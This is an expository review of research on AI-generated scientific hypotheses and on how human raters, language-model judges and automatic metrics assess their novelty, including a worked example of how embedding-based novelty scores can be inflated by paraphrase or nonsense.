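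Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran the largest of these studies, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They started from 121,640 preprints, papers posted online before or without peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The team left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, because developers routinely train models on its full texts.

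The model o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses, some factual background, and the puzzle addressed from each paper. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten or lengthen a fruit fly's life. The authors' answer was that it depends on how much protein the flies eat. Twenty-six models saw only the background and the puzzle, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. A program discarded any background containing a sentence too similar to an author's hypothesis. Two people then checked 300 of the remaining cases. One judged that 92% of them gave no clue to the direction of the authors' answer, and the other judged that 82% gave none.

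Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The team showed each scientist five hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Before rating them, the scientists had to pass a short test on what the terms meant. One question asked which is more probable, that exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve memory.

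| Question | Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1–9 | Rephrases the background | Stands out from the background and follows an unconventional line of reasoning |
| Feasibility | 1–9 | Nobody could measure the variables | The claim is clear and an experiment is easy to picture |
| Probability | 1–9 | Incoherent and very likely false | Very likely true, even without a test |
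| Willingness to pursue it in a new paper | 1–7 | Not at all | Very much |

The novelty scale compares a hypothesis with the supplied background, not with everything scientists have published. The feasibility scale mostly measures whether a hypothesis is specific and testable, so a hypothesis could still get a 9 if the experiment to test it is easy to describe but takes ten years.

Only 6% of the invited scientists took part. Those who gave usable ratings resembled the others in age, publications, citations, earlier work involving AI, and subject, and reweighting the answers to match everyone invited barely changed the results. But none of these checks measures attitudes to AI, which may affect who answers a survey about it. Some recipients sent the team hostile messages, while others wanted to collaborate. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and the consent page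 warned that some might be weak on purpose. The average ratings, which fell near the middle of the scales, are therefore poor evidence of how good the hypotheses were. Comparing the five hypotheses that each person rated is safer, because the person's attitude to AI affects all five ratings.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao and colleagues were interested in what they call substantive nulls, hypotheses whose proposers expect to find no effect and build their argument on its absence. These are rarer than the null hypothesis that accompanies every statistical test. In the barley example, a substantive null would be "road salt has no effect on flowering date, although farmers blame it."

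Human authors proposed a substantive null in about 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the human authors proposed one in 103. Of the 18 models tested on that sample, Llama 3.1 8B proposed the most, with 33, and the reasoning model o3 proposed two. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null, none of the models did. The gap remained when the models read the paper's whole introduction, when they could search the web, and when the puzzles came from journal articles published in 2026.

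Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data discourages models from proposing null hypotheses, since scientists seldom publish findings of no effect. Training models to follow instructions might also have this effect, but the evidence is mixed. After such training, two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses, and a third proposed 3% more.

The study's instructions may also partly explain why models predicted null results less often than human authors did. They asked for "publishable, novel" hypotheses and told the models to be creative. A model that has learned how hard null results are to publish could reasonably leave them out. The team's checks varied the background and the type of model, but not this wording. The human authors also had an advantage because their hypotheses came from finished papers. Some may have seen early data, and some may have found no effect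 and then written as if they had expected none. The gap is well established, but it would probably be smaller if the models were asked to consider null results.

Tests that hide a published hypothesis will hardly detect this weakness. If fewer than one paper in a hundred proposes a null hypothesis, a model that never proposes one loses almost no points.

The models did better on diversity. The team measured this with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Hypotheses from models that answer without reasoning at length were bunched together, while those from reasoning models were as spread out as the human authors' hypotheses. This is encouraging, but the measure doesn't distinguish a new mechanism from a new topic, and a set of nonsensical hypotheses could also be widely spread.

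### What scientists wanted to pursue

Bao and colleagues then examined which ratings went with a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis, comparing each hypothesis with the others the same scientist had rated. An extra point on the probability scale went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis that seemed one point less probable would therefore need to seem about 2.6 points more novel to be equally attractive. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments in those fields cost more.

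Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, an increase of 0.1 was associated with ratings about 0.3 points higher for probability, 0.2 higher for feasibility and 0.3 lower for novelty. Willingness was also 0.13 points higher than those ratings explained.

Some of this is probably bias towards the familiar, but these scientists had also already studied the puzzle and knew how their own study came out. If their hypothesis had been confirmed, a similar one was more likely to be true. They may also have had the right equipment and skills to test such a hypothesis. Someone from another laboratory would have less of a stake in the answer, but would also know less about the problem.

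The most cited scientists in a field were less willing than the least cited to pursue the AI-generated ideas, though both groups rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability about the same. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to matter much when interpreting the ratings.

All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratings don't show how scientists would rate hypotheses from the best models of late 2026. The surveyed authors rated only machine-written hypotheses, so the survey also can't show whether they would have preferred a colleague's.

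### Machine ideas and human ideas, rated blind

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compares research ideas from a language model with ideas from human researchers. It covers only research on prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing what it reads, because such projects need little computing power. Forty-nine researchers each had ten days to write one idea on one of seven topics. They were paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas.

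For each researcher's topic, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced an idea. It retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 5% were left after a program removed near-duplicates. The system then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds and advanced those with the most wins. To check the ranking method, Si and colleagues tested whether the model could identify which of two conference submissions had been accepted, and it was right 71.4% of the time. A third group contained machine ideas that the paper's first author had picked by hand.

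The human and machine ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell them apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'. They also rated them slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference. Matching the topics deals with one problem that *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) identifies in open-ended comparisons. Another problem is prior knowledge, which the paper addresses by tying the human and machine ideas to the same earlier papers.

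The comparison somewhat favored the machine, because its entries were the best of thousands of candidates, while each person submitted a single idea. A researcher with a very good idea might also prefer to keep it for a paper than sell it for $300. Still, the study shows that a system from mid-2024 could write proposals that specialists found more novel than their colleagues' paid submissions. Si and colleagues also proposed a way to find out whether the ideas were any good, which the novelty ratings don't measure.

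### After people carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers turned ideas of both kinds into finished projects, and reviewers rated the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings changed between the plan and the finished project:

| Rating | Machine ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
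| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The machine's ideas lost 1.35 more points overall than the human ideas did, and ended up behind them.

Some of the projects had changed since they were planned. In six of the AI's projects, for example, an automatic evaluation replaced a planned human one. But the follow-up found that such changes explain only a small part of the fall in ratings. The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a plan have to imagine the results and tend to assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Reviewers of finished projects also pay much more attention to how rigorous the experiments were, which reviewers of plans rarely discuss.

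The way the system selected its ideas may have contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine's ideas and also judged the tournament that picked the winners, using only the written plans. If the model and the human reviewers rated the same features highly, such as an ambitious-sounding method, the tournament would have favoured ideas that looked better than they were. The human ideas had not been through this filter, so their ratings would have been less inflated.

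The machine's ideas lost a full point for novelty, which is harder to explain because whether an idea is new shouldn't depend on whether it works. The finished projects may have been more ordinary than the plans, or reviewers may have partly confused novelty with promise. If reviewers did confuse the two, a high novelty rating on a plan is weaker evidence that the idea is new, and this applies to the first study's main result.

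The follow-up is the best evidence that ratings of plans can mislead, but it comes from one small area of computer science and an old model. It also used the cheapest kind of research, and a similar study in biology would cost far more.

### How often raters agree

If two specialists disagree about which of two ideas is better, a benchmark cannot treat both of their ratings as correct. To measure how often this happens, Bao and colleagues collected the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers from the same conference that one set of reviewers had scored differently, and checked whether another set ranked them in the same order. The two sets agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

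A simple model shows what this means for a single reviewer. Suppose that one paper in each pair really is better, and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability *q*. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61

which gives *q* ≈ 0.73. Each reviewer would be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 83% of the time. Adding raters therefore helps a lot, but only with errors that are independent. If every reviewer overrates ambitious plans, a panel of a hundred will too.

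Few studies of machine-written ideas can recruit large panels of raters. Si and colleagues had only about two reviews per idea. In the Chicago survey, the only rater was usually an author of the paper, so the data can't show whether a co-author would have agreed.

Scientists don't always rate the same idea consistently over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,938 ratings of machine-written ideas from 63 researchers in six scientific departments. The researchers rated the ideas in two waves, with one idea repeated unchanged throughout, and their ratings of its overall quality were only moderately consistent. A benchmark that collects human ratings once and reuses them for years doesn't account for such changes. Repeating a few items, as Zhang and colleagues did, is an easy way to measure them.

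### Replacing the raters with a model

Because specialists are slow and expensive, many benchmarks use an LLM judge instead. Bao and colleagues tested three (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) with the same rating guide the scientists had used. The Deep Research model, which can search the web, did best, but no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. The judges gave nearly everything an upper-middle mark, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use the ends of the scale made little difference. The team also tried several automatic measures of novelty, such as how many new word combinations a hypothesis contains, but these predicted the scientists' preferences little better than chance.

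Language-model judges also rated the machine-written hypotheses as more novel. Two of them, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the authors' hypotheses and the machine-written ones separately for 5,000 puzzles. DeepSeek R1 gave the machine-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Feasibility and probability ratings did not differ significantly between the two sets of hypotheses.

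This looks like favouritism, but the survey can't confirm it, because the authors never rated their own hypotheses against the machine's. Si and colleagues' human reviewers, who didn't know the source of each idea, also found machine ideas more novel. The background may also have biased the comparison, because it came from the paper's introduction, which usually leads up to the authors' hypothesis and so tends to make it look like the expected next step. As with HypoArena, blind ratings of both kinds of hypothesis by independent specialists would help to settle the question.

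Finally, Bao and colleagues used the survey to train a judge of their own. They converted each scientist's ratings into pairs, such as a hypothesis rated 8 for novelty and another rated 5. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to give the preferred hypothesis a higher score. For each pair, the training reduces the quantity

loss = −ln σ(Δ − λm)

where Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, *m* is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that gap matters, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Δ is 1 and λ is 0.1. With ratings of 8 and 5, the loss is −ln σ(0.7), or 0.40. With ratings of 6 and 5, it is −ln σ(0.9), or 0.34. The model therefore has more reason to separate two hypotheses when the scientist saw a big difference between them.

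The table shows the share of pairs that each judge put in the same order as the scientist did. The first row is the trained model's average over the four fields.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on scientists' ratings | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
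| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing between the two | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |

Some of these figures are below 50% mostly because the scoring counts ties, such as a judge giving both hypotheses a 7, as mistakes.

A version trained only on biologists' ratings did better in biology, with 69% on novelty. The team reports an average gain of 14 percentage points over the strongest competing judges, but that must refer to judges that score each hypothesis separately. The general version leads the Deep Research model by only two to five points when that model chooses between two hypotheses. The Deep Research model had a serious fault, though, because its choices changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

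Bao and colleagues also point out that their model beats the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the two figures come from different tasks. The reviewers were strangers to one another and scored whole papers, so a harsh reviewer could reverse the order of two papers by chance. The model had to predict the choices of one person who rated both ideas in one sitting. Having two coauthors of a paper rate the same hypotheses would give a fairer human standard.

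The trained model also had an advantage because its prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, while the prompt for choosing between two hypotheses did not. Scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, so a program that only measured this resemblance might predict many of their choices. The team did not compare the model with such a program, so it isn't clear how much the model learned about what makes a hypothesis good. A laboratory that used the model to choose experiments might get more of the ideas its scientists already like.

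## Scoring novelty automatically

Many benchmarks use programs to score novelty. In the Chicago survey, such programs predicted scientists' preferences little better than chance, but the scientists judged novelty only against a supplied background, not against all published work.

### Why novelty is hard to score

Calling an idea new means claiming that nobody has written it down before. A search can disprove this by finding one earlier paper, but it can't prove it, because an earlier paper may be in a journal the search engine doesn't cover or may describe the idea in other words. If a Danish farming bulletin from 1931 (an invented example) argued that warm nights make barley more sensitive to light, the warm-nights idea is old, even if no program ever finds the bulletin.

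Novelty also depends on the date. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) is based on the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. An idea that is new in March may no longer be new in June if somebody else publishes it in between. A fair program therefore searches only work that came out before the idea did, and skips the idea's own preprint. Language-model judges make this harder, because nobody can remove what they learned in training. If many researchers took up an idea in 2025, a model trained on their papers may treat it as common knowledge, though it was new when proposed.

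Finally, novelty comes in degrees. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point scale whose middle grade covers ideas that combine known approaches in new ways, apply them to new contexts or improve on them slightly. Much research fits that description, and people disagree about how much credit it deserves.

In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), Shahid, Radensky and colleagues report that two of them sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. Their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64. They disagreed partly because of the middle category and partly because they used knowledge from outside the papers supplied with each idea. In a second round they used two categories and only the supplied papers, and kappa rose only to 0.68.

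For that second round, they called an idea novel if it differed from every supplied paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation method, combined these in a unique way, or applied them in a new field. This rule is generous, since repeating the lamp experiment on rye might well pass, and many reviewers would call that a routine extension.

### Distance from earlier papers

The automatic scores that need the least computation compare texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Chicago team used to measure diversity. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. An idea counts as new if its embedding is far from those of all earlier papers.

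Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, built a benchmark for AI research ideas that includes a novelty score of this kind, from 0 to 5. A program searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and computes the similarity between the idea and each related paper it finds. It then calculates:

overall similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

distance score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (overall similarity − 0.72))))

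novelty = 0.7 × distance score + 0.3 × an LLM's own estimate

The highest similarity gets the larger weight because one very similar paper is enough to show that an idea isn't new. The second line turns similarity into a score that falls steeply around a similarity of 0.72, slightly above the typical similarity between papers in the LigBench collection.

Suppose the search finds five papers for the warm-nights idea, with similarities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. The average is 0.66, so the overall similarity is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.744, and the distance score is 2.14. If the LLM's estimate is 3, the novelty score is 0.7 × 2.14 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.4.

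The same arithmetic shows how to game the score. The similarities and LLM estimates in this table are invented, and the other values are calculated from them with the formula.

| Idea | Highest similarity | Average similarity | Distance score | LLM's estimate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm nights make barley more sensitive to lamplight | 0.80 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Street lamps lengthen the day that barley senses | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
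| Municipal photons after dusk reset the cereal's seasonal ledger | 0.68 | 0.58 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Barley flowers early because the kerb owes the moon a debt | 0.40 | 0.35 | 4.9 | 0 | 3.4 |

The third idea restates the second in unusual words. Its novelty score is three times as high, although the LLM identifies both versions as old. The fourth idea is nonsense, and it scores highest because no paper resembles it. For comparison, among 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, the accepted papers averaged 2.63 and the rejected ones 2.23.

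LigBench partly protects against both tricks. Before scoring, a model rewrites every idea under four headings, which might turn "municipal photons" back into street lamps. LigBench also scores soundness separately, and the idea about the moon's debt should score badly there. But the novelty score alone doesn't protect against nonsense, because even an LLM estimate of zero can lower an idea's score by at most 1.5 points.

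Small errors in similarity also matter, because near an overall similarity of 0.72, a change of 0.05 moves the novelty score by about 0.5, more than the gap between accepted and rejected papers. Wang and colleagues chose their weights because the resulting scores agreed best with human novelty judgments. The correlation was 0.72 for the mixture, 0.70 for distance alone and 0.65 for the LLM alone. They don't say who made those judgments.

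Distance from earlier work can also mislead on ordinary research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers with questions that models proposed after reading the earlier work behind each paper. The papers' questions were closer to that earlier work. Where there was a single earlier paper, the average similarity was 0.61 for the papers' questions and 0.55 to 0.60 for those of the six models. A distance score would therefore rate the models' questions as more novel, yet specialists who read some of them found many to be narrow, more like small changes to an existing paper than new directions.

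A second embedding program gave the same order but lower numbers, 0.54 for the authors and 0.40 to 0.48 for the models. A constant such as LigBench's 0.72 therefore has to be set again for each embedding program.

### Density of nearby papers

The same distance from the nearest paper means different things in different fields. A gap of 0.3 might be large in a crowded field such as language models and ordinary in barley physiology. Density measures correct for this by comparing how crowded the area around the idea is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are.

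Suppose the warm-nights idea is an average distance of 0.30 from the papers closest to it. The program takes the 100 nearest papers and calculates each one's average distance from its own closest neighbours. If 80 of those averages are below 0.30, the idea scores 80 out of 100. An idea in the middle of a busy topic would score near zero.

Density measures still score nonsense as novel, because it is far from all existing papers. They can also miss a plain copy in a sparse field, since one very close paper may barely change an average over several papers.

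### Changing the library instead of the idea

Testing a novelty score normally requires knowing how novel some ideas really are. Liu and Zhai avoid this by scoring the same paper against different collections of earlier work and checking whether the score satisfies three axioms. The score should fall when the collection covers more of the paper's content or comes from a later period, and rise when the collection is less relevant to the paper.

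The test covered ten systems on AI research papers from ten topics, with 100 papers per topic. The table shows how often the scores from five of these systems moved in the right direction, counting an unchanged score as a failure.

| Change to the collection | Score should | Distance to closest paper | Density | Claim by claim | AI Scientist's judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall | 100% | 99% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
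| Add a paraphrase of it | Fall | 99% | 97% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims among other papers | Fall | 66% | 53% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Use papers from a distant field | Rise | 100% | 99% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Remove the papers it cites | Rise | 59% | 79% | 38% | 64% | 23% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | Fall | 42% | 36% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

NovaScore splits a paper into small statements and looks for each one in earlier work. AI Scientist, an automatic research system, has a novelty judge that searches the literature and gives a yes or no (Liu and Zhai ran it on only three topics). RAG-Novelty gives a language model the paper and some information about retrieved papers, and the model rates novelty from 1 to 10.

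The simple distance measure beats the language models at spotting copies and paraphrases. This is consistent with the example of the municipal photons, because even a small drop in the score is enough to pass the test. A paraphrase might lower the score from 4.0 to 3.8 and leave the old idea looking quite new. Distance does much worse when the paper's content is spread over several earlier papers, because none of them resembles the whole. This case is more realistic, since few researchers would unknowingly repeat an entire paper.

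Real disputes confirm this. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier work that made a submission less novel. Adding that work to the collection lowered the distance score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if the added paper becomes the closest one, and the named work usually ranked around eighth. An average over the nearest 20 papers would have changed more than half the time. NovaScore did no better, at 24%, and its changes were in the wrong direction as often as the right one.

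None of the systems handled the passage of time well. A paper should look less novel when compared with later papers, since they often adopt its idea, but the distance measure usually made it look slightly more novel. Wording changes over time, so both earlier and later papers are worded differently, and embeddings seem to be affected more by that difference than by the spread of the idea.

The tournament that Si and colleagues used to pick the best of thousands of machine-written ideas also failed Liu and Zhai's test. Adding a copy of a paper lowered its ranking, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it about as much.

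OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites the earlier work it relies on, had the best result. In a smaller test on two topics, it identified the planted source for every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and about three quarters of the scattered claims, with no false alarms on 99 untouched papers. Its assessment is also more useful than a numerical score because a scientist can check the cited paper. However, these collections held only one or two thousand papers, and searching the whole literature is much harder.

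### Asking a model for a verdict

Most systems that generate ideas ask a language model how novel each one is. Schopf and Färber tested this with RINoBench, which contains 1,381 research ideas that experts have judged. The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers rated novelty explicitly. Schopf and Färber kept the papers on which reviewers closely agreed, averaged the ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A model then condensed each paper into a short idea and merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation.

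The model under test receives the idea and about 25 abstracts of related work, then outputs a score from 1 to 5 with reasons. Another model, GPT-4.1, compares those reasons with the reviewers'.

The models' reasons matched the reviewers' well. GPT-5's covered about 90% of what the reviewers had said was already known and 86% of what they had said was new. This is partly because the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did, and a longer list is more likely to include the reviewers' points. The models also rarely invented anything.

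The models' scores matched the reviewers' grades poorly. GPT-5 had the best F1 averaged over the five grades, at 17.2 out of 100. None of the seven models correctly identified a single idea that the reviewers had graded "not novel". The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

Schopf and Färber find it somewhat reassuring that the errors averaged about one grade, but a program that answered 3 every time would have done better by this measure. It would have been off by 0.86 grades on the 277 test ideas, compared with 0.93 for the best models.

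A model can give good reasons for a novelty score and still choose a bad score. Two people can agree that the lamps are old news and the interaction with warmth is new, and still disagree about whether the idea is a 2 or a 4. Scoring requires a sense of how much the old and new parts matter, which models seem to lack. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may do better.

Liu and Zhai found that the ICLR novelty ratings used as the answer key are hard to separate from reviewers' overall opinion of a paper. On papers where reviewers agreed on a very high or very low rating, RAG-Novelty's scores correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced the retrieved information with information retrieved for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68, so the retrieved literature made almost no difference. Among accepted papers alone,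 the correlation disappeared. The model was apparently recognising good papers, which reviewers tend to rate as novel.

### Judges against experts

Sinhahajari and colleagues compared model judges with people. For each paper, GPT-5.5 wrote five research questions. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored them alongside the question the paper's authors had pursued. On 50 papers, two specialists compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. Both the model judges and the specialists assessed which question was less obvious.

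| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the papers but with the model judges on only 22% to 40%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that model judges overrate machine-written questions.

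The judges' counts exaggerate this, because GPT-5.5 had five chances and the authors had one. If all six questions were equally good and the judge scored them at random, one of GPT-5.5's would come first five times in six (83%), which is close to Gemini's 41 out of 50 (82%). The experts' preference is harder to explain this way, since choosing the best of five should have helped GPT-5.5 with them too. It also differs from the result of Si and colleagues, whose human reviewers found machine ideas more novel than human ones, so people don't consistently favour either side.

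The experts complained that the models' questions stuck too closely to a single earlier paper, and the judges could detect this when prompted to look for it. Gemini rated each question's closeness to a single earlier paper from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47. Each model wrote five questions, and even the broadest of the five averaged between 1.00 and 1.55, depending on the model. A rubric that covers only originality and whether a question addresses a gap misses this weakness, and a model can easily write a question that sounds as if it addresses a gap.

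### Judges that search the literature

A judge that reads the relevant papers ought to do better than one that relies on memory. Shahid and colleagues built the Idea Novelty Checker on this principle. It works in three steps:

1. A model turns the idea into search queries, and Semantic Scholar returns papers that match the queries or contain similar passages.
2. An embedding program narrows these to 100, and a language model picks the ten that most resemble the idea in field, purpose, mechanism and evaluation.
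3. Another model reads the idea and the ten abstracts, along with 15 examples that experts have labelled, and decides whether the idea is novel.

On 32 test ideas, Shahid and colleagues' checker agreed with the experts 81% of the time, compared with 78% for Si and colleagues' novelty prompt and 47% for AI Scientist's. Shahid and colleagues report agreement about 13% higher than the better of the other two, but the difference between 81% and 78% is one idea out of 32. The people who labelled the test ideas had also written the definition and the examples, which gives their own checker an advantage.

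The checker's verdicts depended heavily on which papers it was given. Shahid and colleagues tested it on 58 ideas that were not novel, changing only the instructions for picking the final ten papers. The checker correctly rejected 90% of the ideas when papers were picked for matching an idea's separate parts, but only 14% when they were picked for general relevance, even though about eight of the ten papers stayed the same. If the two replaced papers were usually the ones that showed the idea was old, a slightly worse search can make an old idea look new. But because every idea in this test was old, a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the 90% doesn't show how well the full system recognises a new idea.

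### One sentence in the prompt

The most thorough test of novelty judges so far is *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), in which Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues gave six models the same ideas under many different set-ups. Shahid had previously led the work on the Idea Novelty Checker.

ICLR no longer publishes novelty ratings, so the researchers took their labels from the text of its 2026 reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which a reviewer praised or disputed the originality of the work itself. A doctoral student checked 50 of these and agreed with 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with ratings in the bottom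 tenth. This left 154 novel and 145 less novel papers. The researchers removed the experimental results from each abstract and used the rest as the idea.

The researchers also wanted to test the judges on machine-written ideas, because those are what people use such judges to score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 of them, each in one pass, given only the name of a research area. They assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated human idea it was paired with.

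The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training data ended before the submission deadline. In the pairwise test, a judge chose the more novel of two ideas from the same area. Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority decided.

On pairs of human ideas, with a detailed prompt that defined novelty, the judges were right between 74% and 84% of the time. That is unimpressive for papers from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. The figures may also overstate how well the judges detect novelty, because the novel papers were rated higher in every way, and a judge that only recognised good papers would have scored well.

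The researchers then tried other wordings. In one, they told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. The table shows how often each judge picked the human idea over the machine's, counting ties as wrong.

| Judge | Detailed prompt | Prompt mentioning reviewers | "Which is novel?" |
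|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 100.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by 52.6 percentage points between the last two prompts, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same prompt change shifted its accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A test using only human papers would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge.

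The mention of reviewers may help because it describes how the researchers picked the human ideas. It may lead the judge to look for the sort of abstract that conference reviewers like, rather than the newer idea. Writing style can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4's gap between the two prompts grew to 68 points when the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan in a common format.

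Other changes had smaller effects. Giving the judges five related abstracts helped some by up to 16 points and made no difference to others. Reducing the models' reasoning from high to low worsened results by at most 7 points and sometimes improved them. Removing the warning against trivial combinations of known methods worsened every judge's results in comparisons with machine ideas, perhaps because the machine tended to write such combinations.

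To see why the abstracts helped so little, the researchers read ten cases in which adding them had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from right to wrong. In one, reviewers had praised a new combination of two mathematical tools for comparing probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 rated it a genuine synthesis, but with them it found each tool in a separate paper and dismissed the combination as direct. In another, an AI had proposed a system linking taste and smell to images, text and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rated this a broad mix of known parts, but with the abstracts it rated the system novel because none of the five papers covered all of it. The prompt had asked for novelty relative to the supplied papers, so GPT-5.4 treated five abstracts as if they were the whole literature.

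A much stronger search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, reached an F1 of 0.78 on deciding whether single ideas were novel, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Purpose-built judges didn't help either. On the set with machine-generated ideas, a plain prompt with low reasoning scored 0.85 and cost $2.59. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, AI Scientist's judge scored 0.77 and cost $82, and the Idea Novelty Checker scored 0.64 and cost $31. The Idea Novelty Checker may have scored low partly because it defines novelty more generously than Sternlicht and colleagues, who counted an idea as novel only if it would satisfy reviewers at a top conference.

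### Comparing two systems

Papers that introduce a new idea generator often report that a judge found its ideas more novel than another generator's. Sternlicht and colleagues imitated this comparison by pairing ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows which ideas were more novel, so they counted how often a new prompt changed the judge's verdict.

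Switching prompts changed between a quarter and a third of verdicts on average, ranging from 13% to 57% across individual judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38% of the pairs under the detailed prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers, so a researcher could have reported either figure. These figures count ties as losses for Opus, and Sonnet often can't decide, so the 38% doesn't necessarily mean that Sonnet preferred the weaker system's ideas.

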